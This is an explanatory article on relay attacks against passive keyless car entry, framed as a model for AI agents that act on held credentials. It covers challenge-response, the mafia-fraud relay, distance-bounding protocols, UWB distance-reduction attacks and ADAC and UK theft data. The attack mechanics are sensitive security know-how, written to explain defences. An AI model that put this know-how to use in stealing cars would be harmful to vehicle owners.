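# Keyless-entry relay attacks as a model for AI agents that act on possession rather than verified intent

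## How does a keyless car decide that its owner is present?

Passive keyless entry lets a driver unlock and start a car when the car detects its key nearby, so the key can stay in a pocket or bag. The door opens when the driver takes hold of the handle, and a push button inside starts the engine. Carmakers began selling such systems in the late 1990s, and Arun Vemuri of the chip maker Texas Instruments has described them as the most common form of car access. The car checks for the key by sending a radio challenge that only its own key can answer, and it unlocks if the response is correct. Thieves can get round this check with a relay attack, which means passing messages unchanged between two genuine devices so that they seem closer together than they are. The car then receives the correct response even though the key may be on a table inside the owner's house.

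An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, payment or database services. To use these tools, it presents credentials, which are data that a system accepts as grounds for access, such as a password, a token or a session cookie. A service can check that a credential is valid, but it may also assume, as the car does, that the right person is behind the request and wants it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat the matter as open and ask industry how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how it might "convey the intent of its actions".

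### From the door handle to the lock

The standard account of how these systems work comes from Francillon, Danev and Capkun, in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, published in 2011. They examined ten models from eight manufacturers. All ten differed in their details, but the general scheme was the same. The car and its key share a secret number, and a normal unlocking goes like this:

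1. The car sends a short low-frequency radio signal, either at regular intervals or when someone operates the door handle. The signal reaches a key one to two metres away.
2. A key within that range wakes up and acknowledges the signal on a second, ultra-high-frequency channel, which carries 10 to 100 metres.
3. The car sends its own identifier and a challenge, a fresh random number, again at low frequency.
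4. The key checks that the identifier belongs to its car, computes a response from the challenge and the secret, and sends it back on the longer-range channel.
5. The car verifies the response and, if it is correct, unlocks the doors.

Some car models skip the wake-up call and send the identifier and challenge immediately. This saves a message but makes every routine signal longer, which uses more energy. Energy also explains the odd pairing of channels, since transmitting at low frequency takes more power than a small key battery can easily supply. Starting the engine requires another exchange, with the key inside the car.

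Only the low-frequency signal provides evidence of where the key is. The strength of its magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so a key two metres from the antenna receives an eighth of the field it would receive at one metre, and a key at ten metres receives a thousandth. Some keys also measure this strength. In *PEPS Block*, a technical description from the chip maker Microchip, the key uses the measurement to work out whether it is inside or outside the car, and sends the result with its encrypted response.

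The key works only at short range. Toyota's *Smart key system*, a page from an owner's manual, gives a limit of about 0.7 metres from the handle for the front doors, and Honda's *Locking/Unlocking the Doors from the Outside* gives about 0.8 metres. The boundaries are not exact, and Toyota warns that the engine may start with the key outside the car if the key is near a window.

### Why an old reply fails

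Early remote controls did not use a challenge. Ross Anderson, in *Protocols*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), recounts that until the mid-1990s a car's remote just broadcast a serial number. From about 1995, thieves had devices that recorded the number and played it back once the owner had gone, which is called a replay attack. Manufacturers responded in part by doubling the code from 16 bits to 32 and advertising more than four billion possible codes. Longer codes did not prevent replay attacks, because a thief who has recorded the code does not need to guess it.

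The remedy is to require a new answer each time. Paulson (2022) gives the example of a key fob in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*. When the fob requests to unlock a particular car, the car picks a random number N and sends {N}K, which is N encrypted under their shared secret K. Only a device with K can recover N, and the car opens only if it gets back the N it just picked, so a recording of an earlier reply fails because it contains an old number.

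If N is n bits long and a thief has recorded r old replies, the chance that one of them fits a new challenge is at most r/2ⁿ. Paulson gives 40 bytes, or 320 bits, as an example of a suitable length. That allows about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different numbers, so no feasible amount of recording would help the thief.

In this kind of check, which engineers call challenge-response, one side sends a fresh random value and the other answers in a way that only the holder of a secret key can. In Anderson's version, the car sends the random value, N, unencrypted and the fob returns it encrypted. As Paulson notes, the fob could encrypt the date and time instead of answering a challenge, but it would then need an accurate clock.

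### What the older keys asked of the driver

Francillon and colleagues sort car keys into four kinds, which differ in what the driver has to do.

| Type of key | To open the door | To start the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Metal key | Turn it in the lock | Turn it in the ignition |
| Metal key with immobiliser chip | Turn it in the lock | Turn it in the ignition, where the chip must also answer the car |
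| Button fob with immobiliser chip | Press the button | Turn the key in the ignition, where the chip must also answer the car |
| Passive key | Have it within range | Have it inside the car |

A metal key works only when someone puts it in the lock and turns it. The lock does not distinguish an owner from a thief with a stolen key, but whoever turns the key is at the car and knows they are turning it.

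The button fob gives up the guarantee that the driver is near the car but keeps most of the guarantee that the driver means to unlock it. It works from tens of metres away, so a press reveals little about where the driver is standing. *Hold the Door!* (2020), a paper on preventing keyless theft, points out that the fob transmits only when the driver presses the button. Presses can still be accidental, as when Anderson took an experimental token home and his dogs gnawed it.

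Carmakers first used challenge-response as an addition to the metal key. The immobiliser, which Europe required in new cars from 1995, is a chip in the key that answers the engine controller over a few centimetres. The driver had already put the key in the steering lock by the time the exchange ran, so the cryptography only had to show that the key was genuine. According to Anderson, it did this well enough that carmakers went on to use it with a push button in place of the metal key, and then extended its range so that it could open the doors too. The driver no longer had to do anything with the key, which the slides for the 2011 talk by Francillon and colleagues list as a feature of the passive system: "No need for human action on the key". An exchange designed to recognise a key now also had to replace the driver's act of turning it.

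### Authentication, authorisation, possession, proximity and intent

*Authentication* means establishing who or what is making a request. In the car, a correct response establishes that the car's own key is answering. The definition in the *Glossary* of NIST's digital identity guidelines includes the inference from a thing to a person. Someone shows that an account is theirs by proving that they possess and control something bound to it, such as a password or a cryptographic device.

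*Authorisation* means deciding whether to permit a particular request, given its purpose and its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the action takes place. A passive system decides largely by where the key is. The doors open only with a button press when the key is far from the car, but without one when the key is a metre or two from the handle. The engine may start when the key is inside. The key and its owner are the same in each case, so a mistake about the key's position leads directly to a mistake about what to allow.

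In everyday speech, *possession* of a key means having it in one's pocket. NIST defines possession and control as the ability to activate and use the device in the exchange. With a metal key, the person who has it is almost always the person who can use it. But a passive key responds whenever the right signal reaches it, so it can take part in an exchange that the owner knows nothing about while it is still in the owner's pocket.

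How close counts as *proximity* depends on the purpose. For a car door, it is less than a metre. NIST requires "physical proximity" between a wireless login device and the computer it serves, and to secure this it limits the radio link's range to 240 metres, the longest it expects of a Bluetooth connection. The limit is meant to reduce exposure to attack and may do so, but it restricts the radio's range instead of measuring the distance between the devices.

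In keyless entry, *intent* means that the owner wants this door open now. NIST uses a narrower notion, authentication intent, which a login process demonstrates only if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, for instance by pushing a button. A face image from a phone's front camera does not necessarily count, because the camera may capture a face while the person is doing something else. The button fob meets this standard, but the passive key does not. The standard covers only the wish to authenticate, so a person can meet it by deliberately pressing a button while being wrong about what the button will do.

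### From a correct reply to a willing owner

When a passive system unlocks a door, it relies on a chain of four assumptions: a correct reply came from the right key, a key that answers is near, the owner is near the key, and an owner who is near wants the car open.

The car checks the reply directly, but a correct reply is evidence of the right key only to the extent that the number the car and key share is secret. According to *Protocols*, researchers or thieves broke all the main remote-entry and immobiliser systems between 2005 and 2015, through weak ciphers, short keys and careless handling of secrets, among other faults. Better cryptography can repair these faults.

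Even with perfect cryptography, a correct reply proves very little. Anderson's example is military aircraft, which identify themselves by challenge-response. Suppose the right response arrives within 20 milliseconds of the challenge. Light travels just under 3,730 miles in that time, and the signal must make a round trip, so someone with the secret is within about 2,000 miles. "But that's all you know", Anderson writes. Concluding more requires further assumptions, such as that the challenger's own equipment did not compute the response, or that every copy of the secret is in equipment that works properly.

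The passive car also relies on the assumption that a key it can communicate with is nearby. As Francillon and colleagues put it, "the car verifies if it can communicate with the correct key". They accept that this works as long as nobody is trying to deceive the system. In Vemuri's description, the car also checks distance, and allows access only if the codes match and the key is closer than a set threshold. But some systems, such as Microchip's design, measure only the strength of the signal that arrives and infer the distance from it.

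No part of the exchange checks whether the owner is near. Toyota's manual says that while the key is in range the doors may be unlocked "by anyone", and Honda tells drivers that they can open the car without carrying the key if someone else within range has it. This is mostly a convenience in daily life, and people have always lent their car keys. Even so, engineers easily treat the key's presence as the driver's. *Hold the Door!* describes the radio exchange as a way to verify "whether the driver is actually nearby", although only the fob responds.

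The car has even less evidence that its owner wants it open. Vemuri distinguishes systems that search continuously for a key from systems that wait for someone to touch the car, usually at the handle. A touch is probably the best evidence of intent that a passive system gets, but the sensor cannot tell whose hand it was, or whether it was a hand. Both manuals warn that heavy rain or a car wash can unlock the doors if the key is in range. The manufacturers limit the risk by having the doors lock again if nobody opens one, after about 60 seconds in Toyota's case and 30 in Honda's. The key's response partly authenticates the driver but contains no information about what the driver intends, although Vemuri writes that the radio exchange serves to "both understand driver intentions and authenticate drivers".

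These assumptions rarely cause trouble, because the person at the handle is nearly always the owner or someone the owner is happy to let in. A system that demanded proof each time would lose the convenience people bought it for. The assumption of nearness differs from the others because a stranger can make it false without the owner doing anything wrong or noticing anything, as Francillon and colleagues showed on every system they tested.

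## How does a relay open the car without breaking the cryptography?

Suppose the owner has parked in the street and gone indoors with the key. Thieves pick up the car's short-range challenge and relay it, unaltered, to the key. The key responds as it would beside the door, and the car unlocks. In the systems that Francillon and colleagues tested, the thieves had to relay messages only from the car to the key, because the key's reply travels much farther and the car does not use it to judge distance.

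The thieves relay a genuine reply, which the key has computed from the random number the car just picked, so the defence against recordings does not stop them. A longer random number would not help either, because it makes an old reply less likely to match, and the relayed reply is new.

The strength of the cipher is also irrelevant, because the thieves never need to read the messages. Francillon and colleagues write that their relay would succeed even against a system using AES or RSA, two of the most widely used encryption methods. Carmakers still had good reason to replace the weak ciphers that researchers broke, because a broken cipher can let a thief copy a key and use it at any time. With a relay, thieves never learn the key's secret and so can't copy it, which means they can open the car only while the genuine key is within reach.

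### The chess amateur and the jeweller

The idea of a relay is older than keyless cars. In one version, an amateur plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. The amateur copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, then plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and continues this way so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. The amateur, who may barely know the rules, will either beat one and lose to the other or draw with both. Neither grandmaster could detect the trick by studying the moves, because a grandmaster chose every one of them.

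*Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) used this comparison to explain a weakness in electronic identity cards. Some of the same researchers had described the weakness at a 1987 cryptography conference. Their earlier paper, *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio), examined a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had designed to let people prove who they were without revealing anything an impostor could use later.

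In the basic version, an authority publishes a large number n, the product of two secret primes. Each cardholder has a public number m and a secret s, chosen so that s² leaves the remainder m when divided by n. To identify herself, the cardholder goes through a short exchange with whoever is checking:

1. She picks a random number r and sends t, the remainder of r² on division by n.
2. The checker sends back a random bit e, which is 0 or 1.
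3. She replies with a, which is r if e is 0 and r × s if e is 1.
4. The checker confirms that a² and t × mᵉ leave the same remainder on division by n.

An impostor who does not know s can prepare for one value of e but not both, so passes each round half the time. The chance of passing k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The checker learns nothing about s that would help in a later impersonation. The *New York Times* quoted Shamir as saying, "I can go to a Mafia-owned store a million successive times", and he said the owners would still be unable to impersonate him.

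Desmedt and his co-authors named their attack the mafia fraud after this remark. A customer is about to pay in a restaurant whose owner is a criminal. Meanwhile, the owner's accomplice is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's and claiming to be the customer. When the jeweller sends a bit e, the accomplice sends it by radio to the restaurant owner, who puts it to the customer as his own question. The customer's answer returns by the same route. The accomplice therefore answers every round correctly, however many there are, and the jeweller concludes that the customer is standing at the counter. As Desmedt and colleagues point out, the jeweller might well know that such a check would be worthless over the telephone. But the presence of a person in the shop makes it hard to see that this check is also remote.

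Part of Shamir's claim is still true. The criminals never learn the secret, and the answers are useless to them once the customer has finished paying. The fraud therefore works only if the two transactions happen at the same time. This requirement hardly limits an attack on a passive car key, which may be ready to answer all day.

Bengio and colleagues reject many people's suggestion that the two sides identify each other so that the customer knows who is asking. They point out that the criminals can forward the extra questions and answers too. Likewise, a key that made the car prove its identity would still answer a relayed challenge, because the challenge really does come from the right car.

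Their own solution was for the checker to put the card in a box that blocks radio signals and keep the box shut until the exchange was over. Francillon and colleagues similarly recommend that car owners keep the key in a metal-lined case until they reach the car. This makes a relay very difficult, but the driver once again has to handle the key.

Bengio and colleagues also note that the exchange would be unnecessary if the checker could compare the cardholder's body with a reliable, unique description, because a stolen secret would be useless to anyone with a different body. They agree with the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons that without such a comparison, the system "is identifying the key rather than the individual".

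### What happened with real cars

Researchers had discussed relays against keyless cars before 2011, but it was unclear whether they would work on modern models. Francillon and colleagues tried them on nine cars and, only in the laboratory, on one aftermarket kit. The cars ranged from two compacts costing under $30,000 to four executive or luxury models costing over $50,000. The team rented some and borrowed others. One came from a manufacturer's representative, and another from an owner who had recently lost a similar car to thieves and wanted to know whether this one was safe.

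The relay opened and started all ten systems over a distance of 7 metres, all nine that the team tried at 30 metres, and all six that they tried at 60 metres. Their summary gives a more cautious maximum of 50 metres, with no line of sight between key and car. One of the ten systems was a kit that clearly had no secure authentication, so the evidence about cryptography comes mainly from the nine cars.

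One model soon stopped signalling if someone pulled the handle and no key answered. In several trials, its alarm went off and stopped only when someone pressed the unlock button on the key. The researchers thought this would deter thieves, though it did not prevent the relay.

Francillon and colleagues tested only ten systems, chosen by availability rather than at random, and did not name the car models. Even in a random sample, all ten would fail about one time in eighteen if a quarter of all designs were safe. The better reason to expect the same result elsewhere is that the flaw lies in the general design. The major parts suppliers all sold systems based on the same pair of radio channels, with different ciphers, and the relay does not depend on the cipher. The researchers conclude only that similar designs are "likely" to be vulnerable, which seems right.

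### Why the delay goes unnoticed

A relayed message arrives late. Radio waves take about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel 30 metres. The researchers' wireless relay took about 120 nanoseconds over that distance, so its circuits added only around 20. The key's reply takes another 100 nanoseconds to reach the car, so the whole exchange takes about 220 nanoseconds longer than it would with the key beside the door.

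Cars set a deadline for the reply, but it leaves ample time for a relay. The team added increasing delays to messages sent to nine of the systems until each stopped opening. The strictest tolerated an extra 35 microseconds (millionths of a second), about 290 times the relay's one-way delay. The most lenient tolerated at least 10 milliseconds.

| Measurement | Time in microseconds | Multiple of the relay's delay |
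|---|---|---|
| Delay from a 30-metre wireless relay, one way | 0.12 | 1 |
| Variation in reply time, steadiest key | 11 | about 90 |
| Extra delay accepted by the strictest system | 35 | about 290 |
| Variation in reply time, least steady key | 436 | about 3,600 |
| Extra delay accepted by the most lenient system | 10,000 to 20,000 | about 83,000 to 167,000 |

From these limits, Francillon and colleagues calculate that a relay could in theory cover between 10 and 3,000 kilometres before the car rejected the reply as too late. These distances assume that only the outward signal is relayed, and they halve if the reply is relayed too. They show how loose the deadlines were, but the researchers tested nothing beyond 60 metres.

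The car has to allow some slack in the timing because a key does not take exactly the same time to reply on each occasion. The researchers recorded ten exchanges with each of eight systems. Average reply times ranged from 0.4 to 24 milliseconds. The car could subtract a consistent delay, but the gap between a key's fastest and slowest replies ranged from 11 to 436 microseconds, depending on the system.

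A car with a tight deadline for the key's reply would sometimes refuse its own key. Francillon and colleagues infer that manufacturers most likely chose long deadlines to avoid locking out customers, but their measurements support this only loosely. They put the usual deadline at 20 to 50 times the variation in reply times, with one exception, but only three of the eight systems they measured fall in that range. The ratios run from about 3 to more than 100. Every deadline exceeded the key's normal variation, as one would expect if manufacturers put reliability first, but the manufacturers do not seem to have followed a common rule.

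Shortening the deadline would not have exposed the relay, because even the most consistent key's response time varied by 11 microseconds, about 50 times the 0.22 microseconds that the relay adds to the whole exchange. In 11 microseconds, a radio signal could travel to a point 1.6 kilometres away and back. A late reply might therefore mean either a relay or a slightly slow key, and a car that rejected every reply that was 0.22 microseconds late would reject many legitimate ones.

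Averaging out the irregular measurements would take too long. The steadiest key's reply times had a standard deviation of about 4 microseconds. To bring the uncertainty in the average down to 0.1 microseconds, the car would need (4 ÷ 0.1)², or 1,600, replies. At 5 milliseconds each, the driver would wait eight seconds at the door, even if the key's average speed never drifted. Timing becomes useful only with keys that reply far more regularly, as distance-bounding protocols require.

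### After the door opens

A relay leaves no physical trace of entry, so the owner has no broken window or forced lock to show the police or an insurer. If the car keeps a log, it can be worse for the owner than no log. Francillon and colleagues warn that it would show that the owner had opened the car, because the original key gave the response. The log is accurate about the key, but it is a mistake to read it as a record of what the owner did.

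The owner may then have to prove that they were not responsible. If property is missing from an undamaged car, or if someone has driven the car and brought it back, the owner has little evidence that another person did it. The researchers suggest that recording the exchanged signals for later analysis might help, but an ordinary list of keys and times would not.

The National Vehicle Crime Reduction Partnership, which brings together British police, government and industry, wrote in *Keyless theft is evolving* (2026) that investigations become more complex when there is no forced entry and little forensic evidence. It was describing keyless theft in general, which includes relay attacks.

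The engine also keeps running when the key is gone. Once the thief drives out of the relay's range, the car may detect that the key is missing, but none of the cars in the 2011 study stopped. Some beeped and others gave no warning. This is a deliberate and sensible safety choice, because a car can also lose contact with a key when the key's battery runs out, and cutting the engine on a motorway could kill someone. Thieves therefore need to satisfy the car's check only long enough to get in and start the engine.

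### How many thefts use a relay?

British figures show that electronic theft is common, but not how much of it involves relays. The Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) reports that police recorded 129,727 motor vehicle thefts in 2024, and cites a Metropolitan Police estimate that thieves use electronic devices in about 60% of vehicle thefts in London. The term covers both signal amplifiers, which can extend the reach of a key, and signal jammers. A jammer can block a driver's lock command so that the doors stay unlocked, but it cannot start the engine. The labels are also unreliable, since Police Professional's *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned* attributes the same 60% to "signal jammers" alone.

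The other main source is the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which covers crimes that households experienced, including those they did not report. One category is theft in which the offender manipulated the signal from a remote locking device. Its share was 36% in the year to March 2020, according to the Home Office, and 40% in 2022/23, according to Police Professional. Auto Express' *Car owners warned as keyless thefts continue to soar* gives 58% for the year to March 2024.

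The apparent steep rise to 58% is based on only 52 incidents. Treated as a simple random sample, they give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 71%. Small samples may also help explain why Auto Express puts the share at 14% for 2019, while the Home Office puts it at 36% for the year from April 2019. When asked for figures on stolen cars, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the survey, replied in *FOI-2025-2972* that the samples were too small for reliable estimates by type of vehicle.

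Police chiefs go further than the survey. In April 2026 their spokesperson said they believed devices such as keyless repeaters and signal jammers had played a part in most recent vehicle thefts in the UK. The statement appears in NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, which welcomes a law making it a crime to possess such devices without a legitimate purpose. Police chiefs see many cases, but their judgement, like the survey, combines several theft methods.

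Some of these methods don't use the owner's key. NVCRP's *24 Hours to Disappear* lists key reprogramming separately from relay attacks, and Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* describes devices that feed fabricated messages into the car's internal network so that the car starts with no key present. Better authentication inside the car could stop a fabricated message, but not a relay attack, which uses a genuine reply from a key in the owner's kitchen.

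No published British figure counts relay thefts separately, and one would be hard to get from the survey because it relies on what victims know, and most did not see the theft. Someone who finds an empty parking space and no broken glass can reasonably suspect an electronic theft, but cannot tell whether the thieves relayed the key, copied it or did without it.

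## Can the car measure how far away the key is?

A car can measure the distance to its key by timing the key's reply, because no radio signal travels faster than light. This was not possible with the keys Francillon and colleagues tested, because their reply times varied by 11 microseconds or more. A key designed for this measurement replies after a short delay that the car knows almost exactly, so any delay a relay adds shows up as extra distance.

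Engineers call this method distance bounding. It times challenge-response exchanges to set an upper limit on how far away the responder is. Suppose the car receives a reply at time t_round after sending its challenge, and the key needs t_processing to produce the reply. The distance d to the key then satisfies

d ≤ c(t_round − t_processing)/2

where c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. An error of 1 nanosecond therefore changes the result by 15 centimetres, and one of 11 microseconds by about 1.65 kilometres.

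For a key two metres away, the signal spends about 13 nanoseconds in the air. The 30-metre relay from 2011 added about 220 nanoseconds to the exchange, which a car using this formula would calculate as another 33 metres. A car that unlocks only for keys within two metres would therefore stay locked.

The limit holds only if the car has the right figure for t_processing. If the car allows 1 microsecond but the key needs only 0.2, every distance comes out 120 metres too short, and a relay from inside a nearby house would pass. An error in the other direction doesn't weaken security, because it makes the key seem farther away than it is. Anyone can do the same by delaying the key's messages, but this only keeps the door shut.

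### One bit at a time

An ordinary encrypted reply is hard to time accurately, because the key has to receive the whole challenge, encrypt it and send back a long answer. Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way round this in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). In their protocol, the key does all the slow cryptography before or after the timed part, and the car times only exchanges of single bits:

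1. The key picks n random bits and sends the car a commitment to them. This works like a sealed envelope, in that the car cannot read the bits yet and the key cannot change them later.
2. The car sends a random bit and starts its clock. The key immediately returns its own next bit, unchanged if the car sent 0 and flipped if the car sent 1. The car stops the clock. They do this n times.
3. The key opens the commitment and signs a record of every bit that it received and sent.
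4. The car checks the commitment, the signature and the time of each reply.

A thief standing at the car cannot wait for the distant key to answer, because the answer would arrive too late. The thief could guess the car's next bit and send it to the key early, but half of these guesses would be wrong, and after a wrong guess the key would sign a record containing a bit that the car never sent. The thief could instead guess the key's answer, but either way the chance of getting through is 1/2 for each round and (1/2)ⁿ for all n rounds.

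Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn designed a simpler protocol for cheap contactless cards, which have little computing power and often work in noisy surroundings. Noise is a problem for Brands and Chaum's protocol because one garbled bit makes the key's signed record differ from the car's. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005) does without the signature. The two devices first exchange fresh random numbers, then each uses these and their shared secret to compute the same two lists of n bits. In each round, the verifier sends a 0 or a 1, and the card returns the next bit from the first list for a 0 or the second for a 1. Looking up a bit takes almost no time, and the verifier can accept a few wrong bits.

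The saving helps a thief, who can question the card in advance and learn one of the two possible answers for every round. Half the time, the verifier requests the answer the thief already has. Otherwise the thief has to guess, and half of the guesses are right. The thief therefore has a 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2), or 3/4, chance of passing each round.

| Rounds | Chance of passing, Brands and Chaum: (1/2)ⁿ | Chance of passing, Hancke and Kuhn: (3/4)ⁿ |
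|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 18 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 315 |
| 48 | about 1 in 281 trillion | about 1 in a million |

Allowing one wrong answer in 48 rounds raises the thief's chance of success seventeenfold, to about 1 in 58,000. Adding rounds lowers it again, and each is so short that the driver would not notice the extra ones.

### When the holder of the key cheats

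A relay deceives an honest owner, but sometimes the key holder is the one cheating. In *distance fraud*, a distant holder makes their own device seem close. Car owners have little reason to do this, but someone confined to their home with an electronic tag might. Both protocols make it difficult because the holder would have to answer before receiving the bit that determines the right answer. In Hancke and Kuhn's version, the two lists agree by chance in about half the positions. The holder can safely answer early in those positions and must guess in the rest, so they pass each round with probability 3/4, the same as a thief.

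In *terrorist fraud*, the distant holder helps an accomplice who is standing next to the verifier, without giving away the secret. The accomplice gets in once and cannot come back without more help. Neither protocol prevents this. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the holder can send the accomplice both lists, which are useless after that exchange. Later protocols link the lists so that anyone who has both can work out the long-term secret. A holder who shares both must therefore trust the accomplice permanently.

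Terrorist fraud matters less for cars than for passports and identity cards, whose holders are not supposed to lend them. A car owner who wanted to fake a theft for the insurance money might try it, but could also just hand the accomplice the key, and no timing protocol can detect that.

### Ultra-wideband keys

A receiver can't time the arrival of an ordinary radio signal to the nanosecond because the signal is too drawn out. Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio can measure distance to within 10 centimetres because it uses very short pulses, which last about 2 nanoseconds in the chips that *Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023) describes. According to Autorevue's *Keyless Go* (2026), Jaguar Land Rover was the first carmaker to sell cars with this protection, in 2018. The Volkswagen group followed in 2019 with models including the Golf 8 and the Audi A3. BMW, Mercedes, Hyundai, Kia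 and others now offer UWB on some models.

In the simplest form of UWB ranging, one device sends a message, the other replies after a known wait, and the first calculates the signal's travel time:

T = ½ × (T_round − T_reply × (1 − k))

This is the distance-bounding formula with a correction, k, for the difference in speed between the two devices' clocks. The correction matters because the wait is much longer than the travel time. The UWB standard allows a clock to run fast or slow by up to 20 parts per million. Over a wait of one millisecond, that can cause an error of 20 nanoseconds, or 3 metres, which is more than the maximum distance from which a key should open the car.

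The devices can avoid the correction by making two exchanges, one in each direction. Each device then times one full round trip and one wait, and the travel time is

T = (T_round1 × T_round2 − T_reply1 × T_reply2) / (T_round1 + T_round2 + T_reply1 + T_reply2)

Each product on the top line combines one time from the car's clock with one from the key's. If the key's clock runs fast, both products grow in the same proportion, so the error is a tiny fraction of the travel time instead of a fraction of the wait. For a key 10 metres away, a clock error of 20 parts per million changes the measured distance by 0.2 millimetres. The method needs more messages and takes longer than a single exchange. All the Apple and Samsung devices that Anliker and colleagues examined used it by default, but some other products used the single exchange, which saves power.

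In the most common UWB design, a device sends a long train of pulses rather than trading single bits as Brands and Chaum proposed. The train looks random to anyone without the secret, and the receiver works out the arrival time by comparing the incoming signal with the train it expects. An attacker's chances depend on how the receiver makes this comparison, so no formula like (1/2)ⁿ gives them. Anliker and colleagues describe the security of this approach as "neither well understood nor easy to prove". They prefer a proposal for the next version of the standard that would let the receiver read and check the bits individually.

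### Making the key seem closer

UWB stops a simple relay, which can only add delay. Researchers have since shown that an attacker who alters the signals instead of just passing them on can sometimes make the measured distance shorter than the real one. The signals still travel no faster than light, but the receiver gets the wrong value for when a message arrived or how long the other device waited.

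In *Ghost Peak* (2022), Patrick Leu, Giovanni Camurati and colleagues caused an error in the measured arrival time that made UWB chips in consumer devices report a distance of 0 metres when the real distance was 12. The attack worked in at most 4% of attempts. At that rate, a car that unlocked after any single close reading would open after about 25 attempts on average. If the car needed three close readings in a row, and each was an independent 4% chance, three attempts would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of unlocking it.

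Repeated readings would not help against the weakness that Anliker and colleagues found in the clock correction, because the attack does not depend on luck and in theory would affect every measurement. The receiver estimates the difference in clock speed from the incoming signal, and an attacker can distort that estimate. On commercial chips, the researchers reduced a measured distance of 10 metres to 0. The weakness applies only to the single exchange, which they say security applications should not use with this kind of correction. They found no manufacturer's documentation that recommended either the single or the double exchange on security grounds. One chip maker's guide no longer recommended the double exchange over the single one, because the correction had made the single one accurate enough.

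The same paper describes a second attack, which makes almost no difference under the current standard. Under the draft of the next standard, it could have reduced the measured distance by more than 90 metres, because the draft allowed much longer messages, which give clock errors more time to build up. That figure comes from analysis and was not demonstrated. The researchers proposed a fix and told the leading chip makers about both attacks before publishing.

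A car can also have UWB without using it to reject a key that is too far away. *Teslas Can Still Be Stolen With a Cheap Radio Hack* (Andy Greenberg, *Wired*, 2024) describes a test by the Beijing security firm GoGoByte in which a relay attack worked against a recent Tesla Model 3 with UWB. Tesla replied that it was improving the reliability of UWB and did not yet enforce the distance check.

These results are good reasons to choose the double exchange and to require several readings that agree, but they do not show that thieves are stealing UWB cars this way. Thieves have easier targets, because many cars still do not measure distance at all.

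### Ten years of tests in Germany

The largest set of tests comes from ADAC, Germany's main motoring club, which since 2016 has tried a relay on every car with keyless entry in its general car test. *Diebstahl von Autos mit Keyless* (2020, updated January 2022) lists 501 cars, of which only 24 were well protected. ADAC rated only the cars with UWB this highly, because its equipment had not opened any of them.

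The Audi A3 gives the clearest comparison. ADAC opened and started examples from 2015 and 2017, but could do neither with one from 2020, which had UWB. A recent date did not guarantee protection, however, since ADAC also opened and drove away an Audi e-tron from March 2021.

In August 2026 ADAC published a summary of ten years of tests on more than 850 cars, and press reports of the results contradict each other. The headline of ADAC's press release, *Zehn Jahre Keyless-Test*, states that almost half can still be opened illegally. Politis' *Συναγερμός για τα αυτοκίνητα χωρίς κλειδί* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that about a third can be started and that 70% of models have improved protection. Autorevue gives the 70% as a share of all 850 cars. But Avto magazin's *Tatovi ne potrebujejo ne ključa ne razbitega stekla* (2026), citing the German magazine *Auto Motor und Sport*, reports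 that ADAC opened 710 of the 850 cars (84%) and started 682 (80%).

The 2022 list included 24 well-protected cars, and ADAC has added about 350 cars since then. Even if all the new cars were well protected, the total would be 374, or 44% of 850. Counting the 37 models whose keys had motion sensors as protected too would raise this only to 48%, so the 70% figure cannot describe the whole database. "Almost half" cannot be the share of all 850 cars that ADAC could open either, because it had already opened about 470 by January 2022, which is 55% of 850. The figures of 710 and 682 fit the earlier results, so they are the ones to use for the database as a whole.

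The lower figures probably describe recent models. Results from earlier rounds allow a rough check. Most of them come from a security vendor's page, Car Lock Systems' *ADAC*, but they agree with the club's own figure for January 2022, and Politis also gives 44 protected models for 2023. The approximate result for 2024 comes from BornCity's blog post *Keyless systems in cars in 2024 still easy to hack*.

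| Date | Cars tested | Cars that resisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 360 | 4 | 1.1% |
| January 2021 | 405 | 11 | 2.7% |
| November 2021 | 486 | 21 | 4.3% |
| January 2022 | 501 | 24 | 4.8% |
| January 2023 | 567 | 29 | 5.1% |
| August 2023 | 616 | 44 | 7.1% |
| 2024 | about 700 | about 70 | just under 10% |
| August 2026 | about 850 | about 140 not opened | 16% |

In 2024 ADAC could open and drive away about 630 cars. By August 2026 it had opened 710 and started 682. Of the 150 or so cars it added between those dates, it opened about 80, or 53%, and started about 52, or 35%. These estimates are rough because the 2024 total of 700 cars tested is a round number. If the total was really 710, the shares fall to 51% and 31%. Either way, they are close to "almost half" and "a third".

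The 70% is probably the remainder after the "third", meaning recent cars that ADAC could not start, whether or not it could open them. Auto Świat's *Ten kluczyk może ułatwić kradzież auta. ADAC bije na alarm* supports this reading, since it reports that one car in three can still be stolen and also gives the figure as 30%. The 2022 list has several cars that opened but did not start, including five Renaults. Thieves could still steal what was inside them.

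| Reported figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|
| 84% opened | All cars tested since 2016 |
| 80% started | All cars tested since 2016 |
| Almost half opened | Recent models |
| A third started | Recent models |
| 70% better protected | Recent models that ADAC could not start |

If this is right, protection has improved much faster than the running total suggests. About 14% of the cars that ADAC added between May 2020 and January 2022 resisted the attack, compared with about 41% of those it added between August 2023 and August 2026.

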